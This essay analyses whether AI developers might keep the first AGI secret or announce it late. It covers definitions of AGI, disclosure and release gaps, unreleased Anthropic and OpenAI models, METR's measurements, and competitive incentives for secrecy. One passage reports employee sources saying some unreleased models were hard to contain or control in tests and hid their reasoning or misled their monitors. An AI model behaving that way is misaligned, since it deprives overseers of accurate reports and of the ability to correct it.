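# Why the first AGI might be kept secret or announced late, with or without a race

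## What it means to reach AGI and to announce it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Several large AI companies have said they intend to build one. The first company to build one will probably know before anyone else because, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues, the most advanced systems will first exist inside the companies that develop them. That company can then tell the public immediately, wait, or say nothing.

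In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee, predicts that AGI would by default stay secret for some months, and that the leaders of the project that built it would try to prolong the secrecy. A broader claim is that a developer could keep AGI secret whether or not rival companies or states are competing to build it first. Secrecy is more surprising when there is no rival, because the obvious motive for hiding a discovery is the fear that somebody else will use it.

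People also disagree about whether AGI already exists. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both suggested that it had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, though neither specified a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

### Three definitions and the dates they give

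OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A short briefing titled *AGI* by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives a more specific definition, under which an AI is AGI once it can take over almost all work that isn't physical and do it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last months. Kokotajlo's definition is stricter than both, requiring AI to be at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, skill or job.

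A steadily improving AI system could meet different definitions of AGI years apart. In the spring of some year, it might outperform people at most paid desk work but lose track of any project longer than a few weeks. By winter, it might complete months-long projects at an expert's level in nearly every desk profession, and two years later it might match the best person in every cognitive field, from mathematics to trial law. The system would have become AGI in the spring on one reading of the charter, that winter by METR's definition, and two years after that by Kokotajlo's. If the company waited to announce AGI until the day the system met Kokotajlo's definition, it would not have hidden AGI by that definition, but it would have hidden it for more than two years on that reading of the charter.

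The order of these dates is only partly fixed. Any system that passes Kokotajlo's test also passes METR's, so METR's date cannot be later than Kokotajlo's. The charter's date could fall almost anywhere, because "economically valuable work" might include bricklaying and nursing. If it does, a system could outperform every living expert at desk work and still not meet the charter's definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point out that the wording does not specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. OpenAI also departs from this wording in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which uses the much looser phrase "generally smarter than humans".

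Differences of this kind move forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two phrases sound nearly equivalent. The survey is old by the standards of the field and is weak evidence of when AGI will come.

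The same system can also meet one definition of AGI and fail another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against six approaches to defining the term. Only the approach that measures task performance supported the claim. Approaches based on a ladder of capability levels, on human psychometric tests and on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. An economic definition gave no answer without evidence that the systems had replaced workers, and a sceptic would decline to answer yes or no. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts carry limited weight, but the disagreement among them does not depend on fine judgements. Aguilera Briones concludes that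 whoever sets the working definition also determines when anyone can say that AGI has arrived. A developer that wants more time can therefore adopt a stricter definition without lying.

Some definitions of AGI rule out keeping it secret. Those that METR lists include a system that generates $100 billion in profits and one that raises world economic growth to 10% a year. Nobody could hide growth that fast, and profits that large would be very hard to hide. The question of secrecy makes sense only if AGI means a capability, something a system can do whether or not anyone outside has seen it. From here on, AGI has the meaning given at the start, the ability to do nearly all cognitive work at the level of skilled humans, which is close to METR's definition.

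### Five dates that can come apart

Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide deployment and from its effects on society. For the question of secrecy, the stretch between existence and deployment needs a finer division. Five dates matter:

- the capability exists;
- its developers recognise it;
- a government learns of it;
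- the developer or a government tells the public;
- the public gets access.

AGI may exist before anyone recognizes it, because developers have to test a finished model to learn what it can do. Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can settle whether a system has broad, real-world abilities. Government officials may also know about AGI long before the public does, so the date they learn of it needs separate treatment. Kokotajlo thinks that even a project with bad intentions would bring in the White House early, since a president who already knows is unlikely to side with a whistleblower.

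An announcement is a public statement by the developer or a government that a system with this capability exists. A release gives outside users access to the system. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The disclosure gap is the time between when the capability first exists and when the public hears of it. The release gap is the difference, in time or in ability, between a developer's best internal system and its best released one.

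Four hypothetical cases show how the dates can combine. In each, a laboratory finishes training an AGI in January and realizes in March that it has one.

| Invented case | A government learns | The public hears | The public gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secret | Never | Never | Never |
| Delay | April | November | The following year |
| Announcement without release | March | March | Never |
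| Announcement that nobody believes | March | March | Never |

In the delay case, the disclosure gap is ten months, but the laboratory concealed something for only eight of them, because it had nothing to disclose from January to March. An outsider in August could not tell the delay from the permanent secret.

A company can announce a system without releasing it, and the system is then not secret, however long the company holds it back. Stix and colleagues think it likely that companies will use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly for those systems' whole working lives. A company could do that while publishing everything about what the systems can do. AGI Society reports a case of partial openness from September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open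 question about the equations of fluid flow. A company can also hold a system back because it fears the system itself. Late in 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told the news site Axios that unreleased models were too dangerous to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

An announcement that people don't believe has the same dates as an announcement without release. Whether people believe it is a separate matter that depends on what outsiders can check. If the laboratory publishes test results that nobody can reproduce, rivals may dismiss the statement as fund-raising, and the public will know roughly as little as before, although nobody has hidden anything. A similar dispute, about a still larger claim, took place in November 2026. After an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with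 the company's Claude model, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that this was a strange superintelligence if it could not yet learn to drive as a 17-year-old does, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

Independent verification is the natural remedy, and one contract has provided for it. OpenAI and Microsoft's October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI and required a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to a history of the clause by the programmer Simon Willison, the two companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process remained unchanged. A declaration would move valuable rights from one company to the other, which gives everyone else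 a reason to want it checked.

A company has announced AGI if it publishes results from which any specialist could see that its system does nearly all cognitive work. This holds even if the company calls the system "our strongest model yet" and never mentions AGI, because the announcement depends on the capability disclosed. If a newspaper prints a leaked memo and the company declines to comment, the secrecy is weakened and may be over, but nobody has made an announcement. If a company sells a system for half a year before its customers discover how much it can do, public access comes before recognition, and the disclosure gap involves no concealment.

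### The argument with two branches

An adversarial race is a competition in which each party expects to lose something important if another reaches AGI first. Two laboratories that would each be content to see the other succeed are not in an adversarial race, even if both are working as fast as they can. In its charter, OpenAI warns of a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. If OpenAI kept that commitment, its race with that project would end.

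The claim that AGI might stay secret with or without a race can then go into five steps:

1. When a developer reaches AGI, either it is in an adversarial race or it is not.
2. If it is, an announcement would help or provoke its rivals, so it has a reason for silence.
3. If it is not, other reasons remain, among them time for testing and fear of a public backlash.
4. In both settings there are realistic circumstances in which these reasons outweigh the reasons to speak, and in which the developer can keep the secret.
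5. So in both settings the public might hear of AGI late.

Most of the difficulty is in step 4, because people have reasons to do many things they never do. Step 1 also needs some care, because the developer acts on what it believes. A laboratory that wrongly believes a rival is close behind will behave as though step 2 applied to it.

The conclusion is that the first AGI "might" be kept secret or announced late, which is much weaker than saying it "will" be. If the first developer recognised what it had and told the public that week, that would refute "will" but not "might". To refute "might", a critic has to find an obstacle that holds in every realistic case. The obstacle could be technical. Kokotajlo concedes that concealment would be much harder if AGI had to learn from millions of live interactions with customers, though he expects that it will not have to. It could also be a legal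 duty to disclose that developers cannot evade, or a disadvantage of waiting so great that no sensible developer would accept it. The arguments for secrecy with and without a race can also fail separately. A critic might accept that rivals hide things from one another but see no good motive for silence in a developer that has no rival.

Companies' stated plans do not settle whether the first AGI will be kept secret. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) defends OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment", under which society meets each successive level of capability and has time to adjust to it. A long secret would break that policy. But Altman also foresees periods in which the company trades some of its users' freedom for safety, and in its charter OpenAI expects safety and security concerns to reduce what it publishes. The policy is evidence against the claim that OpenAI will keep AGI secret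 for long, but hardly evidence against the claim that it might, since a company can change its principles.

A developer might delay announcing AGI with or without a race, but the reason for the delay affects when it would end. A developer hiding from rivals loses its motive once they catch up, while one waiting for its safety tests should announce when the tests are done, whatever anyone else has built. This difference makes the argument testable, though it can look impossible to disprove because its conclusion is the same in both cases.

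### A rule for one more month of silence

The weighing in step 4 can be put in a single line. The rule is this text's own illustration and comes from no source. A developer stays silent for another month while

**A + T + B > D + hL**

All the terms refer to the coming month. The term *h* is a probability, and the rest are values in some common unit. Each includes only the difference that an announcement would make.

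*A* is the advantage the developer keeps over its rivals. Gwern, in *Winning arms races*, describes how the first AGI would set other countries racing to build their own, because they would know it could be done. An announcement is enough to tell them that, and a release also lets them train their own models on the system's outputs, a technique known as distillation. So *A* is smaller when a developer is deciding whether to announce its system than when it is deciding whether to release it. For an announcement, *A* may be very small. Kokotajlo used to believe that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless.

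*T* is the time secrecy adds for testing and security. It is easy to overestimate, because a company can announce a system and keep testing it in private. Secrecy adds time only if an announcement would create pressure to release early, or attract thieves before the defences were ready. The company also has to use the time, since, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some preparation cannot begin until people know what they are preparing for, which is much of Altman's case for showing society each step.

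*B* is the backlash the developer avoids. Kokotajlo lists public anger, general chaos, and being shut down by opponents among the things a project's leaders would fear. If the backlash would come anyway, a month later and just as strong, *B* is close to zero. *B* is larger if the developer expects to be harder to stop by then, or to have better answers.

On the other side, *D* is the revenue, capital and staff that the developer loses by waiting. Secrecy keeps customers from buying the system and investors from funding the developer because of it. A contract that benefits the developer when it declares AGI, as OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft in effect did, adds to *D*.

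The expected damage from a leak is *h* × *L*, where *h* is the chance that the secret leaks during the month and *L* is the damage if it does. An announcement would also have revealed the system, so *L* covers only the harm of being found out: lost trust, official investigations, and the suspicion that there is more to hide.

Because the rule compares one month at a time, *T* has to include progress towards a later payoff. A developer three months from finishing its tests may accept a month that looks bad on its own in order to complete them. The rule also describes what a developer would do given what it cares about, which may differ from what it should do. It doesn't apply to a company that has not yet recognised that its system is AGI, or to one that a government has ordered to keep quiet.

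Without rivals, *A* disappears, and silence depends on whether *T* and *B* alone make the left-hand side large enough. But *D* also shrinks, because no competitor is waiting to take the customers. A race increases both *A* and *D*, since hiding becomes more valuable but a rival may announce first and collect the money and the recruits.

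## How far laboratories' private models already run ahead of public knowledge

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then announced and released it on 14 March 2023. Apart from a few outside testers, people had no official word of what the model could do until that day, so the disclosure gap and the release gap were both about seven months. OpenAI said at launch that it had spent about six months of that time making the model safer, so routine testing was enough to produce a gap of that length.

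By 2026, public knowledge of some of the strongest models no longer lagged as far behind as public access did. Anthropic and OpenAI now describe some of their strongest models while withholding them, so people can read about a capability for months before anyone outside the company can use it.

### Models that the public has heard of but cannot use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, after METR had tested it in March, and withheld it from general release. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published that April by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, examines Anthropic's claim that the model had made its staff about four times as productive. Anthropic called the figure consistent with its "own internal experience of the model". Redwood Research thought the claim very unlikely if it meant that the model was worth as much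 as having every employee work, think and hold meetings at four times the speed. Even if the figure is wrong, the claim shows that Anthropic's staff used the model before the company disclosed it.

Around July, AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* put the delay in releasing Mythos at "4 months and counting" and raised the concern that such delays, even well-meant ones, widen the gap between internal and public AI. The same notes list two delays imposed by the US government, which put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable and restricted the public deployment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

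In its August 2026 Risk Report on the dangers of its own models, Anthropic disclosed that it was already using a stronger system, "Model 2", internally. Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, one of Anthropic's own tests, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic considered this a smaller advance than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It reported no new warning signs in Model 2 and said it was holding the model back because the usual pre-release testing was unfinished.

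Two more models followed within months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic told METR about three unreleased models under code names. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. This Model 2 is almost certainly the Model 2 of the Risk Report. METR published the list on 5 November, so the public heard of Model 3 at most three months after its training ended, and of Model 4 at most two. But the public learned only code names and training dates, which fall short of an announcement because they leave out what the models can do.

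OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach, publishing a model's work without releasing the model. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it released 722 manuscripts from the system behind its proposed Navier–Stokes solution. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web. Mills (2026) writes in the Axios report *AI employees sound alarm* that the model "helped generate" the solutions, which leaves open how much people contributed.

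Anyone with the training can check a proof without access to the model, so a verified manuscript is firmer evidence than a benchmark score that only the company can reproduce. But it is evidence only about mathematics, and a system that proves hundreds of theorems may still be unable to run a long project in another field. Finished manuscripts also don't show how often the system failed.

In the last case, from November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude for a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years. Mills writes that the mathematician presented a proof, but not that other mathematicians have confirmed it, so in late November the result was still an unverified claim. Even if the proof turns out to be wrong, the episode will have shown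 that Anthropic has a version of Claude that nobody outside the company can use, though it will be much weaker evidence of how far ahead that version is.

| Model | Earliest date inside the company | Disclosure | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (training finished) | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By March 2026 | April 2026 | Withheld, still so around July 2026 |
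| Model 2 | July 2026 (training finished) | August 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 |
| Model 3 | August–September 2026 (training finished) | By 5 November 2026, code name and date | None by 5 November 2026 |
| Model 4 | September–October 2026 (training finished) | By 5 November 2026, code name and date | None by 5 November 2026 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September 2026 | September 2026, through its results | None by 24 November 2026 |
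| "Research" version of Claude | By November 2026 | November 2026, through its claimed proof | None by 24 November 2026 |

The column of internal company dates is the least reliable. Training can end weeks after a model first shows a new ability, and staff may start using early versions before training ends.

### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

Measuring how much better the private models are takes more than dates. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to learn whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so it had to look at the models Anthropic had not released.

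According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

METR tracked the progress of Anthropic's models using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score so that models of different ages and strengths can be compared. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

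METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7-times speed-up Anthropic had reported in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model because it adds newer models that were still private, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump at Mythos, but that the data points for the internal models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Outsiders were therefore underestimating both how far Anthropic had got and how fast it was moving.

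The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that different choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

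Anthropic also uses its private models internally. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. The polls do confirm that staff were relying on a model the public could not use, and METR thinks most of the recent acceleration probably comes from AI.

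Anyone outside METR and Anthropic has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

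METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covered the same models. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 was plausible. One of its leading indicators implied 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

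Nothing in the public version was false, and the two numbers are close. But "not yet" would have led readers to think the company was some way short of doubling its speed, when Anthropic privately thought it might already have done so. The difference mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review nearly four months after 15 July.

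### Converting index points into months

Jacob Brinton has calculated from METR's report that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 index points ahead of its public ones. His figure is unconfirmed. If it is right, it seems to give the release gap in months after one division. The best score on Epoch's public index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, so:

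**gap in months = 12 × 5 ÷ 15 = 4**

But the 5 and the 15 come from different scales. Anthropic scored Mythos Preview and its earlier models on both internal and external benchmarks, and *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos results, warns that the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Dividing one by the other is like dividing a temperature difference in Fahrenheit by a rate of warming in Celsius. METR's figure of 1.9 avoids this problem because it is a ratio of two speeds on the same scale, so the size of a point cancels out.

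Points on METR's scale can be converted into time, but only by using Anthropic's own speed on that scale. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic gained 15 AECI points a year before October 2025. At 1.9 times that speed, it would now gain 28.5 points a year, and 5 points would take about two months. They would take a little over three and a half months with METR's lowest estimate of the acceleration, 1.1, and about six weeks with its highest, 2.9. They would take four months only if Anthropic had not accelerated, but METR found that it had.

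Even on a single scale, a 5-point gap is not much more than the error on one model's score. Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is 154.0, with an uncertainty range of nearly 7 points (151.5 to 158.4). An average over several pairs of models is less noisy than a single pair, but it hides how the gap changes between releases. The gap is narrowest on the day a company releases its best model, and it widens each time the company finishes a better one and keeps it private. Today's gap can therefore be well above the average.

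It would be better to measure the lead in months instead of points. Someone with the full data could count the months between an internal model first reaching a given score and a public model matching it.

The index also leaves out the advantage companies get from running the same model with more compute. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, loosely estimates that AI companies run their systems with 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. If he is even roughly right, a laboratory could have much more capable AI than the public does, even on the day it releases its best system.

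### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than any they have released, and that both have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. According to the sources, the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it.

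The sources described a debate about whether to stop releasing frontier models and use future ones only internally. Some people inside and outside the companies questioned whether to train new models at all. Others favoured keeping the strongest systems inside the companies and giving customers narrower products for business, science or mathematics.

In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes that stronger models exist. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

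More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and the existence of stronger models is consistent with what METR saw. "Far more powerful" is harder to assess because the sources are anonymous and the phrase comes without a test result or a number. Several employees also told Mills they fear that executives will put profit before safety, which gives them a reason to stress how strong the models are. The phrase goes beyond Anthropic's description of Model 2 in August, but the company had finished at least two more models by late November, so both accounts could be accurate.

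Mills also writes that internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, as AI leaders have long predicted they will. That threshold is higher than AGI, so we can't tell from this whether either company has AGI. But it is evidence against either company secretly using a vastly superhuman model, at least as far as these sources knew.

### The record against Kokotajlo's estimate

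In his 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically hears of a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first exists. GPT-4's gap of about seven months falls within that range, but the gaps for Anthropic's 2026 models are mostly shorter. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 less than two months after its training ended, Model 4 came to light within about two months, and only Model 3's gap could have reached three months. For Mythos Preview and the two mathematics systems, the record includes the disclosure date but no firm starting date.

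These few cases do not refute the estimate. Kokotajlo measures from when the capability first exists, which may be well before training ends. The gaps for Models 3 and 4 would also be longer if a code name does not count as telling the public about a capability. The disclosures depended partly on arrangements that a company could end, since METR learned of Models 3 and 4 because Anthropic invited it in. Nothing in the record tests his prediction that a project's leaders would deliberately prolong the secrecy around AGI itself.

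When models improve faster, a shorter gap between internal and public models can hide just as much progress. If Anthropic now improves its models 1.9 times as fast as before, a three-month gap hides as much progress as a gap of nearly six months did at the old pace. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to grow in months too.

Most of this evidence concerns late release, which is much weaker than secrecy. By the end of August 2026 anyone could read that Model 2 existed, roughly how it compared with Mythos 5 and why Anthropic was holding it back. The mathematics models were even less secret, since their owners were publicizing what the models had done. These cases show that a laboratory can use a system every day for months without releasing it, which is a condition for hiding AGI. They do not show that it could stop people from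 learning what the system can do, or that it would want to. GPT-4's seven months, the thin disclosure of Models 3 and 4, and the cautious wording of the public Risk Report are stronger evidence on that point, but they are smaller in scale.

The record is also biased towards short gaps, because it includes only cases that somebody has disclosed. If a laboratory had trained a remarkable model two years ago and told nobody, the average would be too low and no outsider could correct it. METR's data from Anthropic include a 2022 model that the company never released, listed as "Unreleased 2022".

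Outside inspection can reduce this uncertainty. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models during that period. This makes it less likely that any of the four was then hiding a far stronger system, but METR relied on the companies to identify their most capable models. The exercise covered only these four developers and a single month.

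## How competition between companies affects the decision to disclose

In 2026, laboratories often withheld their best systems from outsiders but seldom kept the existence of those systems secret. A company in an adversarial race has reasons to do both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy and so make it harder for the public to debate the risks of superintelligence. But most of the usual reasons for secrecy in a race are reasons to withhold a system, which a company can do even after announcing it.

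### The argument for silence

The argument has four premises:

1. News that AGI is possible would spur rivals, and the people who fund them, to try harder.
2. Releasing the system would let rivals copy part of its ability by distillation.
3. Scarce computing power earns more in automated AI research than in sales to customers.
4. A lead grows while the company hides it.

Until somebody builds AGI, a rival's board has to allow for the chance that current methods will never get there. An announcement removes that doubt and makes it easier to justify borrowing for another data centre. Anthropic's chief executive accepts something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". How much an announcement speeds rivals up depends on how much harder they could work. If Kokotajlo is right that they will race about as hard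 as they can regardless, it makes almost no difference. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which can be true only if some of them are still holding back.

Investors may still have more doubts than researchers do. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* describes a letter to investors in which Aschenbrenner, founder of the hedge fund Situational Awareness, calls the gap between the AI laboratories and the markets "the widest since ChatGPT". News of AGI might close that gap, and some of the resulting investment would go to rivals. However, Anthropic's shares fell after its mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors clearly do not always reward a striking result, even at the company that produced it.

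A rival can distill a model by training its own model on the answers, which takes only an ordinary customer's access and a very large number of questions. The company can ban suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning, but customers must still be able to read the answers. Distillation is therefore a good reason to withhold a system but no reason to hide its existence, because an announcement gives a rival no answers to train on.

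Computing power is scarce, and a chip that is serving a customer can't be used for research. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each frontier laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. Those AI workers would need chips. As an example of the trade-off, a former frontier-company researcher said in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries.

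That comparison leaves out what the company could do with its sales revenue. Suppose it can sell $100,000 worth of computing power for $200,000 and spend the proceeds on chips. It gives up some research this year and can do twice that amount next year. Keeping the computing power for research makes sense only if research this year is worth more than twice as much as the same research next year, which it might be in a close race. But an announcement uses almost no computing power, so a shortage of it is a reason for secrecy only if customers who heard of the system would force the company to sell access.

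The claim that a hidden lead grows doesn't separate the effect of using the system from the effect of hiding it. Suppose that AGI lets a company improve its models 1.9 times as fast as its rival does. After six months, its lead has grown by 5.4 months of the rival's progress. If the company had instead announced the system on the first day, and the news had made the rival 10% faster, the lead would still have grown by 4.8 months, so silence added only 0.6 months. Silence would matter more if the announcement also revealed how the company had built the system.

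The assumption that the leader keeps its speed advantage may also be wrong. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that sceptics of METR's findings on Anthropic attributed the company's faster progress to spending on computing power, which was growing even faster than the models' capabilities. If they are right, a company that gave up sales to protect its lead could lose the money it needs to keep that lead.

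| Premise | Reason to withhold access | Reason to hide the system's existence |
|---|---|---|
| News spurs rivals and funders | Only if the release breaks the news | Yes |
| Release permits distillation | Yes | No |
| Computing power earns more in research | Yes | Only if news creates pressure to release |
| The lead grows while hidden | Yes, if rivals could copy or use the system | Only by what rivals gain from the news |

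The argument for hiding AGI from competitors therefore depends mostly on how they and their funders would respond to the news. The argument for withholding access to the system is much stronger, because it applies even if everyone already knows the system exists.

### What 25 researchers expected

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers what companies would do with systems that could speed up AI research. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked about AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, which is a much lower bar than AGI.

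Seventeen of the 25 respondents expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, unseen by the public. They were more divided on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a more qualified answer. Some of those six thought it would vary by company, since Meta, for instance, had a more open culture than OpenAI.

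Field and colleagues also counted the interviews in which each reason came up:

| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Preserving a competitive advantage | 12 |
| Internal use | Limited computing power | 10 |
| Internal use | Security and the spread of capabilities | 6 |
| Public release | Financial pressure | 10 |
| Public release | Government intervention | 7 |
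| Public release | Business model and culture | 6 |
| Public release | Value of specialised uses outside the company | 4 |
| Public release | Knowledge would spread anyway | 3 |

One person could mention reasons on both sides, or raise a reason without being persuaded by it, so these counts don't show how many interviewees held each view. The reasons for internal use are mainly reasons to withhold access. Interviewees who cited competitive advantage mostly meant that a company would not want to give its rivals a tool for improving their own models. One PhD student gave distillation as a reason to keep the largest model private, but expected the company to distil that model itself into cheaper ones for customers. The company could then sell AI widely without ever releasing its best system.

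The sample is too small and too selective to show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues recruited seven people through publications on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal connections and recommendations. People who had thought about secret intelligence explosions were probably more willing to talk about them. The first author developed the categories of reasons alone, so it is unknown whether a second reader would have chosen the same ones. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to classify the transcripts for the division into ten, six and four.

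The interviews are more useful as a list of motives than as a forecast. They took place before Anthropic and OpenAI publicised models they were withholding in 2026, so the interviewees were not simply describing those cases. Those cases support the expectation of more internal use.

### Patel's argument that release will stop paying

In December 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that as companies automate AI research, they will have steadily more to lose and less to gain from releasing their best models.

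A release already takes a lot of work that doesn't improve the next model. Patel lists building classifiers to filter dangerous requests, designing the product, securing it with cloud partners, and dealing with lawyers and the press. The company also has to train the model in skills that customers want but AI research hardly needs, such as designing slides. A company that spends a few weeks on this work loses little progress when research moves slowly, but much more when AI is doing the research and each week brings more progress.

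Patel also expects a political backlash. He thinks AI is a year or two from automating some white-collar jobs from start to finish. If each new model then threatened another group of workers, a company might use its next model only for research to avoid a reaction from the public or the government.

Patel, by contrast, expects revenue from current models to matter less. A company that believes superintelligence is near may expect to earn far more by getting there first than by selling a little more of what it has now. Patel supports this with estimates from Aschenbrenner's letter, in a passage that *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes. Aschenbrenner estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude usage, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of its computing power goes to training, experiments and its own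 use of Claude.

These figures need some caution. Anthropic is one of the largest investments of Aschenbrenner's fund, and he is married to Amodei's chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times. He may know the company unusually well, but he also has a large stake in its success. Even if the estimates are accurate, they show only where the computing power goes. A company can use most of its computing power for research and still depend on customers to pay for it.

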